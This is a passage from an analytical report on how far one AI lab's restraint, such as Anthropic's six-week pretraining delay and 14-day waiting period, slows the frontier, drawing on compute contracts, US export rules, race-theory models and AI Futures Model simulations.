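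The freed chips would not necessarily go to a rival lab, because much of the world's AI compute is probably used for other things, such as recommendation systems, smaller language models and tools for biology. But frontier labs have been expanding fastest and can pay high prices, as Anthropic did for Colossus 1.

The calculation is different for factories that have not been built yet. Suppose chipmakers are planning production for 2029 and will build capacity for 100 million units if one lab signs for 20 million of them. If the lab declines, they expect other buyers to take 12 million of those 20 million, so they build capacity for only 92 million, and supply in 2029 is 8% lower. With supply growing 2.5-fold a year, production reaches any given level about one month later.

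The result depends mostly on how much of the missing order other buyers would take. If they took all of it, the lab would have no effect on supply. If they took none, production would fall by 20% and the delay would be nearly three months. Nobody knows the proportion, but it is probably lower for an order placed years ahead than for chips ready today, because few other customers can promise to buy so much so early.

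During a pause in training, a lab could also keep its chips and use them to run more safety experiments or serve more customers, or leave them idle. The lab would still have to pay for the chips, but rivals couldn't use them, as they could if the lab handed them back. A lab can't redirect everything that runs its models, however. When a cloud company sells access to a lab's model on the cloud company's servers, the lab may be unable to move that capacity to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

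If a lab withholds its best model, some customers will buy a rival's instead, and their payments will help that rival rent chips. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a rival spent the same share, each $10 billion of annual sales that moved to it would pay for about $5.8 billion of extra compute a year.

*An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in that period, so a sales lead is no more secure than a benchmark lead.

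### What Anthropic has promised to buy

A lab has to order capacity years before it knows what its customers will want. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and might be unable to pay if it bought too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Buying capacity late is expensive. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million.

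The alternative is to sign long contracts. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, in a securities filing it amended on 2 November 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Nearly a third of that is minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The newsletter writer Sean (2026) lists the terms in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

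| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for a breach by Microsoft or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

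These contracts make a long pause expensive, but they leave more room for a short one than their total suggests. Of the $451.6 billion Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. The rest averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs to grow a great deal to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

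Anthropic also has large reserves. At the end of September it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If revenue stopped growing and costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter level of about $31 billion a year, Anthropic would fall short by about $33 billion in the first year and $80 billion in each later year, and its reserves would last until roughly early 2030. This is a crude estimate, because the payments won't be evenly spread and a company in that position would cut other costs. Still, a delay of a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic unless it drove away a large part of its customers, though years without a competitive new model might.

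Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. This also gives it some freedom to be cautious about safety, much more than a lab would have if it had ordered enough computing capacity for its most optimistic forecast.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell AI products that compete with them. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

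Amazon also finances Anthropic. It invested $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and has agreed to a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these terms from Amazon's quarterly report. If Amazon fell behind on its data centres, Anthropic could lose access to chips and credit at the same time.

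These investors have little formal say in what Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. So Amazon and Google can't vote to make Anthropic train its next model sooner. Their power comes from what they supply and from being able to decide whether to finance the next expansion.

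SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, has more direct leverage. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic made a series of deals to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. According to InterCapital, an early agreement worth up to $45 billion let either side leave with 90 days' notice. Such a clause would let Anthropic give up capacity it no longer wanted, but it would also let SpaceX, a competitor, take away capacity it still needed.

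Competition may limit Anthropic more than its contracts do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He says the company's core plan is for AI systems to help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Yet Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay the same month it listed its shares. Neither its contracts nor its new shareholders prevented a delay of that length.

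### How a US rule could slow Moonshot

The Chinese lab Moonshot shows how much a developer's pace can depend on other people's decisions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese labs rent in other countries. Renting allowed them to use Nvidia's best products without importing them.

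On 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted that route. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau now also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The bureau says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

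Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If Moonshot's next models start about five months behind the frontier, as Kimi K2.6 did, its gap just before each new release would reach about 11 months on a six-month schedule and 17 months on a twelve-month schedule.

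In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) suggests that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. That implies research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the time between releases depends on research speed, Moonshot would have to lose about three quarters of its compute for that time to double. Moonshot's forecast of a doubling therefore makes sense only if it rents most of its compute abroad, or if it can't train a large model at all on what remains.

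The actual effect could be smaller. The rule requires licences rather than banning every rental, and Moonshot may be able to use Chinese chips instead, though these are a limited substitute for now. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. But even if the interval lengthened by only a few months, the cause would be a decision in Washington, not Moonshot's own views about how fast to go.

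If the rule forces a data centre in Malaysia to turn Moonshot away while other customers are waiting, the data centre can rent the same machines to someone else. The US government can therefore change who leads without much reducing the world's total compute.

### How far labs create the hardware trend

A few AI labs helped to cause the growth in hardware by showing investors what more chips could do. The sales data are consistent with this. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and then about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI). Had they grown only 2.5-fold in 2023, they would have ended the year at about 40% of their actual level and taken almost another year to reach that level. OpenAI's own contribution was smaller than this difference if another company's chatbot would soon have started the same boom.

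Most of the growth since then has also depended on people's willingness to spend. Computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so sales of computing power can grow 2.5-fold in a year only if spending on chips grows about 1.9-fold. Chips would probably keep improving for some time without any particular lab. But the spending depends on whether investors and cloud companies expect AI to pay for itself, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is some of their best evidence that it will.

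The two labs will have more influence over supply if they take a larger share of it. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will be taking half of new AI compute by the end of 2027 and will control most of the world's available compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. His forecast assumes that the industry can add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing so quickly unless AI speeds up the economy.

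If Patel is right, each of the two labs might take about a quarter of new capacity. If one of them then withdrew its future orders and other buyers took up 60% of those orders, as in the earlier example, production would be 10% lower and the world's supply would run about six weeks behind. The effect would be larger if investors took the withdrawal as a sign that AI would earn less than they had hoped, and lent less to every other lab.

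## Race theory: whether rivals slow down or speed up

When one lab holds back, its rivals may use the opening to go faster, or they may feel less pressure and slow down too. In the formula for the length of a pause, F represents this reaction and is negative if followers speed up. Economic models of races explain what determines the sign of F but are much less useful for predicting its size.

### Substitutes and complements

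*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) showed that whether aggressive competition is profitable depends on how rivals react, which in turn depends on whether the firms' actions are strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Two labs' research efforts are strategic substitutes if more effort by one makes extra effort less worthwhile for the other, and strategic complements if it makes extra effort more worthwhile, as in an arms race.

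Suppose labs A and B each put 10 units of effort into research, and A commits to cutting its effort to 9. If the efforts are substitutes and B's best reply is to add 0.5, total effort falls from 20 to 19.5, and leakage is 50% because B offsets half of A's cut. If they are complements and B also cuts 0.5, total effort falls to 18.5. The number of rivals also matters, because four rivals that each add 0.25 would cancel A's cut.

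### What decides the direction in AI

A large prize for the winner can lead labs to match a competitor's restraint rather than exploit it when they also fear a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N labs that each choose how much of their compute to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If they avoid one, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π, with better odds for labs that arrive earlier.

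When one lab slows down, every rival becomes more likely to win the prize. Extra speed shifts the odds most in an even contest, so a rival that had little chance before now gains more from going faster. But it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because the prize is more likely to be its own. For labs that start level, this second effect is stronger, and rivals slow down slightly in response to a small cut, if

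Π/B > N(N − 2).

With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the ordinary business, and with five labs, more than 15 times. A larger prize makes every lab race harder to begin with, but also makes the labs more likely to slow down when one of them does.

Followers that depend on copying slow down when the leader stops, whether or not they want to race. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If the rival has been keeping pace until now, it would then advance at only a third to two thirds of its usual speed.

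Copying also makes a lead less valuable. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real labs publish late and keep some work secret, which restores part of the reward for racing.

Labs can also learn from each other's accidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait so they can learn from a rival's experience. If the lab about to go first holds back, the labs waiting to learn from it must wait longer or take the risk of going first themselves.

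Customers can push rival labs toward safety or toward speed, depending on what they will pay for. If they prefer safer models, a lab that adds safeguards takes business from careless rivals, who then have a reason to match it. If they mostly want capability, a lab that holds back loses them to a rival, and their money helps pay for the rival's chips. A hospital may well pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a global catastrophe, because it gets nearly the same protection whichever lab it buys from. Customers are therefore more likely to push labs to match each other's ordinary reliability than to match each other's restraint at the frontier.

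### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model covers how careful the winning team is, but not when the team finishes. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

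A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity e is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters a lot and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

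- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. If it would have, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams raise the risk because each has a lower chance of winning, and so less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain from cutting it stays the same.

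When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team must lower its own safety level to s − Δ, which is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level at which the leader still wins. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

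The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1.

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Information about rivals raises the risk partly because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions deeply, while a leader that sees it is far ahead can add precautions only until it is completely safe. The middle column shows the exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. When ability matters most and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

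These results rely on two strong assumptions: that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Under the first assumption, a follower can always win by giving up slightly more safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes that assumption by making the winner partly a matter of luck. In its model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more. States also compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close, so publishing benchmark scores could either reduce competition or intensify it.

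Armstrong and colleagues have the teams choose their safety levels simultaneously, which rules out a unilateral commitment. If their model is changed so that the leader commits first, a modest promise of extra safety can raise the risk of disaster, while a drastic one can lower it, at least when the follower can see the promise and trust it. For example, suppose two teams have full enmity and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Without a promise, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it promises 0.4, the follower can win with a safety of just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it promises 0.9, the follower can win with just under 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. The leader loses the race under either promise, but the follower takes only as much risk as it needs to win.

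### Leaders and followers

In economists' models of patent races, firms watch each other and adjust as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this work to 1980s papers by Harris and Vickers and by Fudenberg and co-authors, which examined how followers get discouraged and sometimes leapfrog the leader. Firms in these models typically work hardest when they are neck and neck. A follower that is far behind has little hope of winning the patent, so it cuts its effort, and the leader can then ease off too.

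If the leader pauses, the gap shrinks and a discouraged follower has a reason to try again. Gan's contest rule, which assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5, gives a sense of the size of this effect. With two labs, arriving a month sooner raises a follower's chance of winning by 0.9 percentage points if it is two years behind, 1.5 points if one year behind, and 1.9 points if level.

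Adding the fear of catastrophe back in changes the answer for close followers. With two labs and a prize worth three times the ordinary business, Gan's equations imply that when the leader slows down, a follower with less than a one-third chance of winning speeds up, while one with a better chance also slows down. A follower with a one-third chance is about nine months behind, which is close to the average Chinese lag of seven months. The nine-month figure comes from illustrative parameters, but in this model distant followers speed up and close ones slow down whatever the parameters.

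*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, describes a different danger of pausing. If hostility between the states is only moderate, or the trailing state is fairly weak, that state waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. A pause that lets it catch up could therefore lead it to use technology it would otherwise have avoided.

### Recent models of restraint by one player

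Several models from 2025 and 2026 deal more directly with what happens when one side holds back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value, because a disaster would hit them whether they took part or not.

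Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic about what a lab can achieve by acting alone. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary of the finding by UChicago Harris (2026). The companies' research efforts are then complements, and the commitment can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals would have little reason to slow down if the lab could drop its promise as soon as they did.

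Gan also finds that rivals slow down when one lab does, but only modestly. Three labs each start with half their compute in capability research, and Gan assumes this gives a 75% chance of catastrophe during takeoff. Takeoff begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. If one lab cuts its research share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, it would fall to 6%.

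Most of the improvement comes directly from the lab that holds back. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's equations would be about 61%, so their reaction contributes only about four of the 18 percentage points. They also take only slightly longer to reach the end of the takeoff period, about 20 months instead of 18. When one lab makes a smaller cut, to 10%, the others go down only to 46%.

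The labs in Gan's model wouldn't voluntarily keep a joint promise to delay. Acting together, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only its own third of the hazard and fears losing the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a regulator. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which a single hazard rate λ summarizes:

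- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a joint safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may end up either racing or keeping to a safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9, in which a leader slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms earn more than they would by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. In both cases the follower races until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its entire lead before it learns whether its rival will slow down.

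Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead in private before its rival notices and responds. Another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that this problem grows during a pause. The chips that pile up while both sides wait would let a side that cheats advance faster, so the other would have less time to react.

Models of rivalry between states also give some support to restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, so one side's visible restraint could change the other's choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could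 lead countries to a moratorium, but its model has each country choose only once, so it can't show how a laggard would respond to a leader's pause over time.

People in one experiment responded to a rival's restraint with more restraint of their own than patent-race theory would predict for discouraged followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their risk of a setback. When players were level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also tended to make players less careful.

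A leader that slows down would give players like these a safe example to follow and a smaller gap to worry about. But it would also lose its lead and come under more pressure to speed up again. This evidence is tentative because Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns only after the data failed to support their two original hypotheses, that players' choices depended on the level of risk and on their attitudes to it.

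### How large the reaction might be

According to race theory, one lab's restraint is more likely to spread if there are few labs, if they all believe a catastrophe is likely, if followers depend on copying, and if each can see what the others are doing. We can't predict from theory alone how much rivals would slow down or speed up, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured. Gan, for example, chose the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If a head start mattered half as much, they would spend only 8% and the takeoff period would last 29 months instead of 18. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95% and the takeoff period would last less than 15 months.

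Economists have estimated the size of a similar problem in climate policy. Carbon leakage is the share of one group of countries' emissions cuts that is offset by resulting increases elsewhere. If the group emits 100 million tonnes less and other countries emit 14 million more in response, leakage is 14%. It occurs partly because the group's lower demand for fuel makes it cheaper for everyone else, and partly because factories that pay for carbon lose business to foreign competitors that don't.

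Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found that leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, averaging 14%, when countries did not tax the carbon in imports. Babiker (2005) obtained figures as high as 130% in a model where heavy industry relocates easily, which would mean the cuts raised world emissions. Observed leakage has tended to be low. For instance, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing.

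Both routes have counterparts in AI, since a lab that holds back frees chips for other buyers and may lose customers. The reaction could be much stronger here, because many software customers can switch to another lab's model within days, while a steel company needs years to build a plant abroad. But labs that copy the leader find progress harder when the leader stops, whereas cheap fuel doesn't become harder to burn when one country stops using it.

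A more basic difference is that emissions add up, so if a country emits a tonne less and nobody reacts, the world emits a tonne less. But the date when a capability first arrives depends only on whoever gets there first, so a rival can cancel most of a leader's delay without changing its plans. The carbon comparison fits better for the danger from each lab's own models, which does add up across labs. A lab that makes its models safer reduces the total even if its rivals change nothing.

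## Simulations of what a slowdown buys

Race models show which way rivals might react to a slowdown. Estimating its effect in days or months also requires a model of how AI research proceeds. The most detailed public one is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the main estimates of what Anthropic's recent measures would achieve all come from it. Each estimate assumes that certain companies adopt a measure. For a single developer, that assumption matters as much as the size of the estimated effect, because a delay at one lab delays the frontier only if no other lab reaches the same capabilities first.

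### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows a company that is trying to automate its own research. Its AI becomes more capable when the company uses more compute for training or develops better software, which produces more capability from the same compute. Software improves through research, which needs people, AI agents and chips for experiments. Research gets harder as the company uses up the easier ideas.

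AI speeds up this process in two ways. As AI gets better at coding, the company can set up experiments faster. As AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called "research taste", the company learns more from each one. Taste matters more in the later stages, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run, however much coding help it has. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. In slower ones, progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

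Most of the published delays refer to one of these milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, so it could do nearly all white-collar jobs.
- A superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional.

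The AI Futures Project estimates when the first milestone will be reached by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. It then adjusts the trend for likely changes in compute growth and for AI's own contribution to research.

Rivals play only a small part in the model. Its 2025 description covers a single project, and an example run that Lifland published in December 2026 includes a "leading lab" in the United States and a lab in China. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, so a delay calculated for the leading lab is best read as a delay at Anthropic, which would delay the frontier only if OpenAI and Google waited too.

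### The six-week pretraining delay

Only Anthropic delayed its pretraining, so Lifland's estimated delay of two to three days applies to Anthropic alone. The delay is 5 to 7% of the 42 days planned.

The percentage is so low because Anthropic's other research continued. Smaller experiments ran through November and December, so the run that starts in January can use methods and data that would not have been ready six weeks earlier. annawang (2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal for compulsory testing, and gives it as a reason not to block training itself.

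What Anthropic does lose is six weeks of help from the new model. If that were the only loss, and the new model made research r times as fast, the delay would be

42 × (1 − 1/r) days.

A loss of two to three days implies that the new model speeds up research by only 5 to 8%. If it sped up research by 30%, the loss would be about ten days, and if it doubled the speed, the loss would be 21 days. The same six-week delay could therefore set research back much further at a time when each new model did a large share of the work on the next.

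The true delay may be a little longer, as Lifland suspects. RogerDearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If the simulation leaves this out, the true delay would be longer still.

The two to three days measure the delay at Anthropic alone, without counting any rival's progress, so competition does not explain why the delay was so short. Anthropic could have postponed dangerous capabilities at its own company by the full six weeks if it had stopped all its research and not made up the time afterwards, but OpenAI would then probably have reached them first.

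### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a lab may not use a new model to improve later models until a set time after training. The lab loses some of the new model's help, as it does when it delays pretraining, but the loss recurs with every generation.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after it trains each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei also wants a law requiring frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The two middle columns of the table show Lifland's median estimates. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, for which Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model.

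| Waiting period | Who would adopt it | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic alone | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies under US law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of figures fit together well, but since they share a model, one can't confirm the other.

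By the later milestones, the delay is longer than a single waiting period because the waits accumulate. They accumulate only partly, since the lab continues its research with the last model to complete its wait. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate, supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days of delay. Gould and Bostock found a delay of 37 days, less than half of that.

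Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment, but the figures for 14 days are based on the assumption that it keeps waiting throughout takeoff. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A lab might then avoid the rule by making many small improvements and using each one immediately. annawang's version would prevent this by comparing every saved copy of a model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

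If Anthropic waited 14 days each time and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would automate its research two weeks later, but OpenAI could still automate its own on schedule. Anthropic would also find it harder to recover from a four-week delay late in takeoff than from one today, because a rival whose AI does its research makes more progress in four weeks. The 14-day promise sets Anthropic back little now, but would set it back more at the stage when the promise starts to have an effect.

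### Measures that cover every American lab

Limits on compute could slow research much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their chips and cap the share used to make models more capable. In their example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute for this. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

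The year depends on the other companies accepting the cap. In Parrack's figures, 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This suggests that a lab that cut its share from 64% to 15% would work at about half its former speed. If it did so alone, after a year it would be about six months behind a competitor that had started level with it. The competitor would slow down only to the extent that it relied on the first lab's ideas.

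In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) explain that a cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has most of its effect later. They would ideally combine the two. Time gained later may be worth more for safety. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from summer 2026, one argument for slowing down late is that more capable AI can by then help with safety research and governance.

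The same proposal includes a temporary halt, in which the US government would forbid every company to improve its frontier models, including unreleased ones. Even this might not stop all progress, because companies could prepare training data in advance and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. The estimate assumes that Chinese labs make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and that a halt would cut off the supply of new ones. Anthropic also attributes China's closeness to the United States to distillation and loopholes in export controls, in a text that calls for the government to act on both. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If Interconnects is right that distillation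 played only a small part in Moonshot's Kimi K3, the catch-up time may be closer to the American lead of four to eight months, and a halt would gain perhaps half as much time.

No single American lab could gain a year by slowing down alone. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would keep going, and Chinese labs could go on copying them. Even for the country as a whole, the AI Futures Project thinks domestic measures can gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years or potentially decades.

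These estimates could understate the benefit of slowing down if companies use the time to improve their security. American companies can't yet reliably keep a foreign state from stealing their weights, so if they race to build a very powerful model, China might have a copy soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if its companies slowed down while they improved their security. A single lab can help without the others, since it decides how well to protect its own weights. Anthropic's pretraining delay was partly to improve security. If it prevents a theft, it will have done far more to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading than one would expect from the two to three days.

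To illustrate what a year might be worth, the AI Futures Project also supposes that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help to compare one lab's control over timing with its control over safety. If three labs contribute equally and independently to the 75%, and one of them makes its own models perfectly safe while the others change nothing, the chance falls to about 60%. That is nearly half of the reduction from national regulation, without any delay. It is an upper limit, because no lab knows how to make its models perfectly safe.

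### How much depends on judgement

The AI Futures Project bases only some of the model's parameters on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". The estimates for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says both are highly uncertain. Even with a median of two months, there may be a large chance that the true figure is much lower or higher.

The forecasts have moved by much more than the delays. In April 2025, the group's earlier model put full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The new version put it three to five years later, mainly because the group changed how it modeled AI's help with research, and less because of new evidence. By the summer of 2026, team members' median dates ranged from 2027 to 2030.

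This history only partly undermines the estimated delays. Each delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, one with the measure and one without, so an error in the starting date affects both runs and partly cancels out. An error in takeoff speed does not cancel out, because that speed determines how much each new model would have helped. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, has said that he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date when takeoff begins. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. A waiting period would gain more time in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

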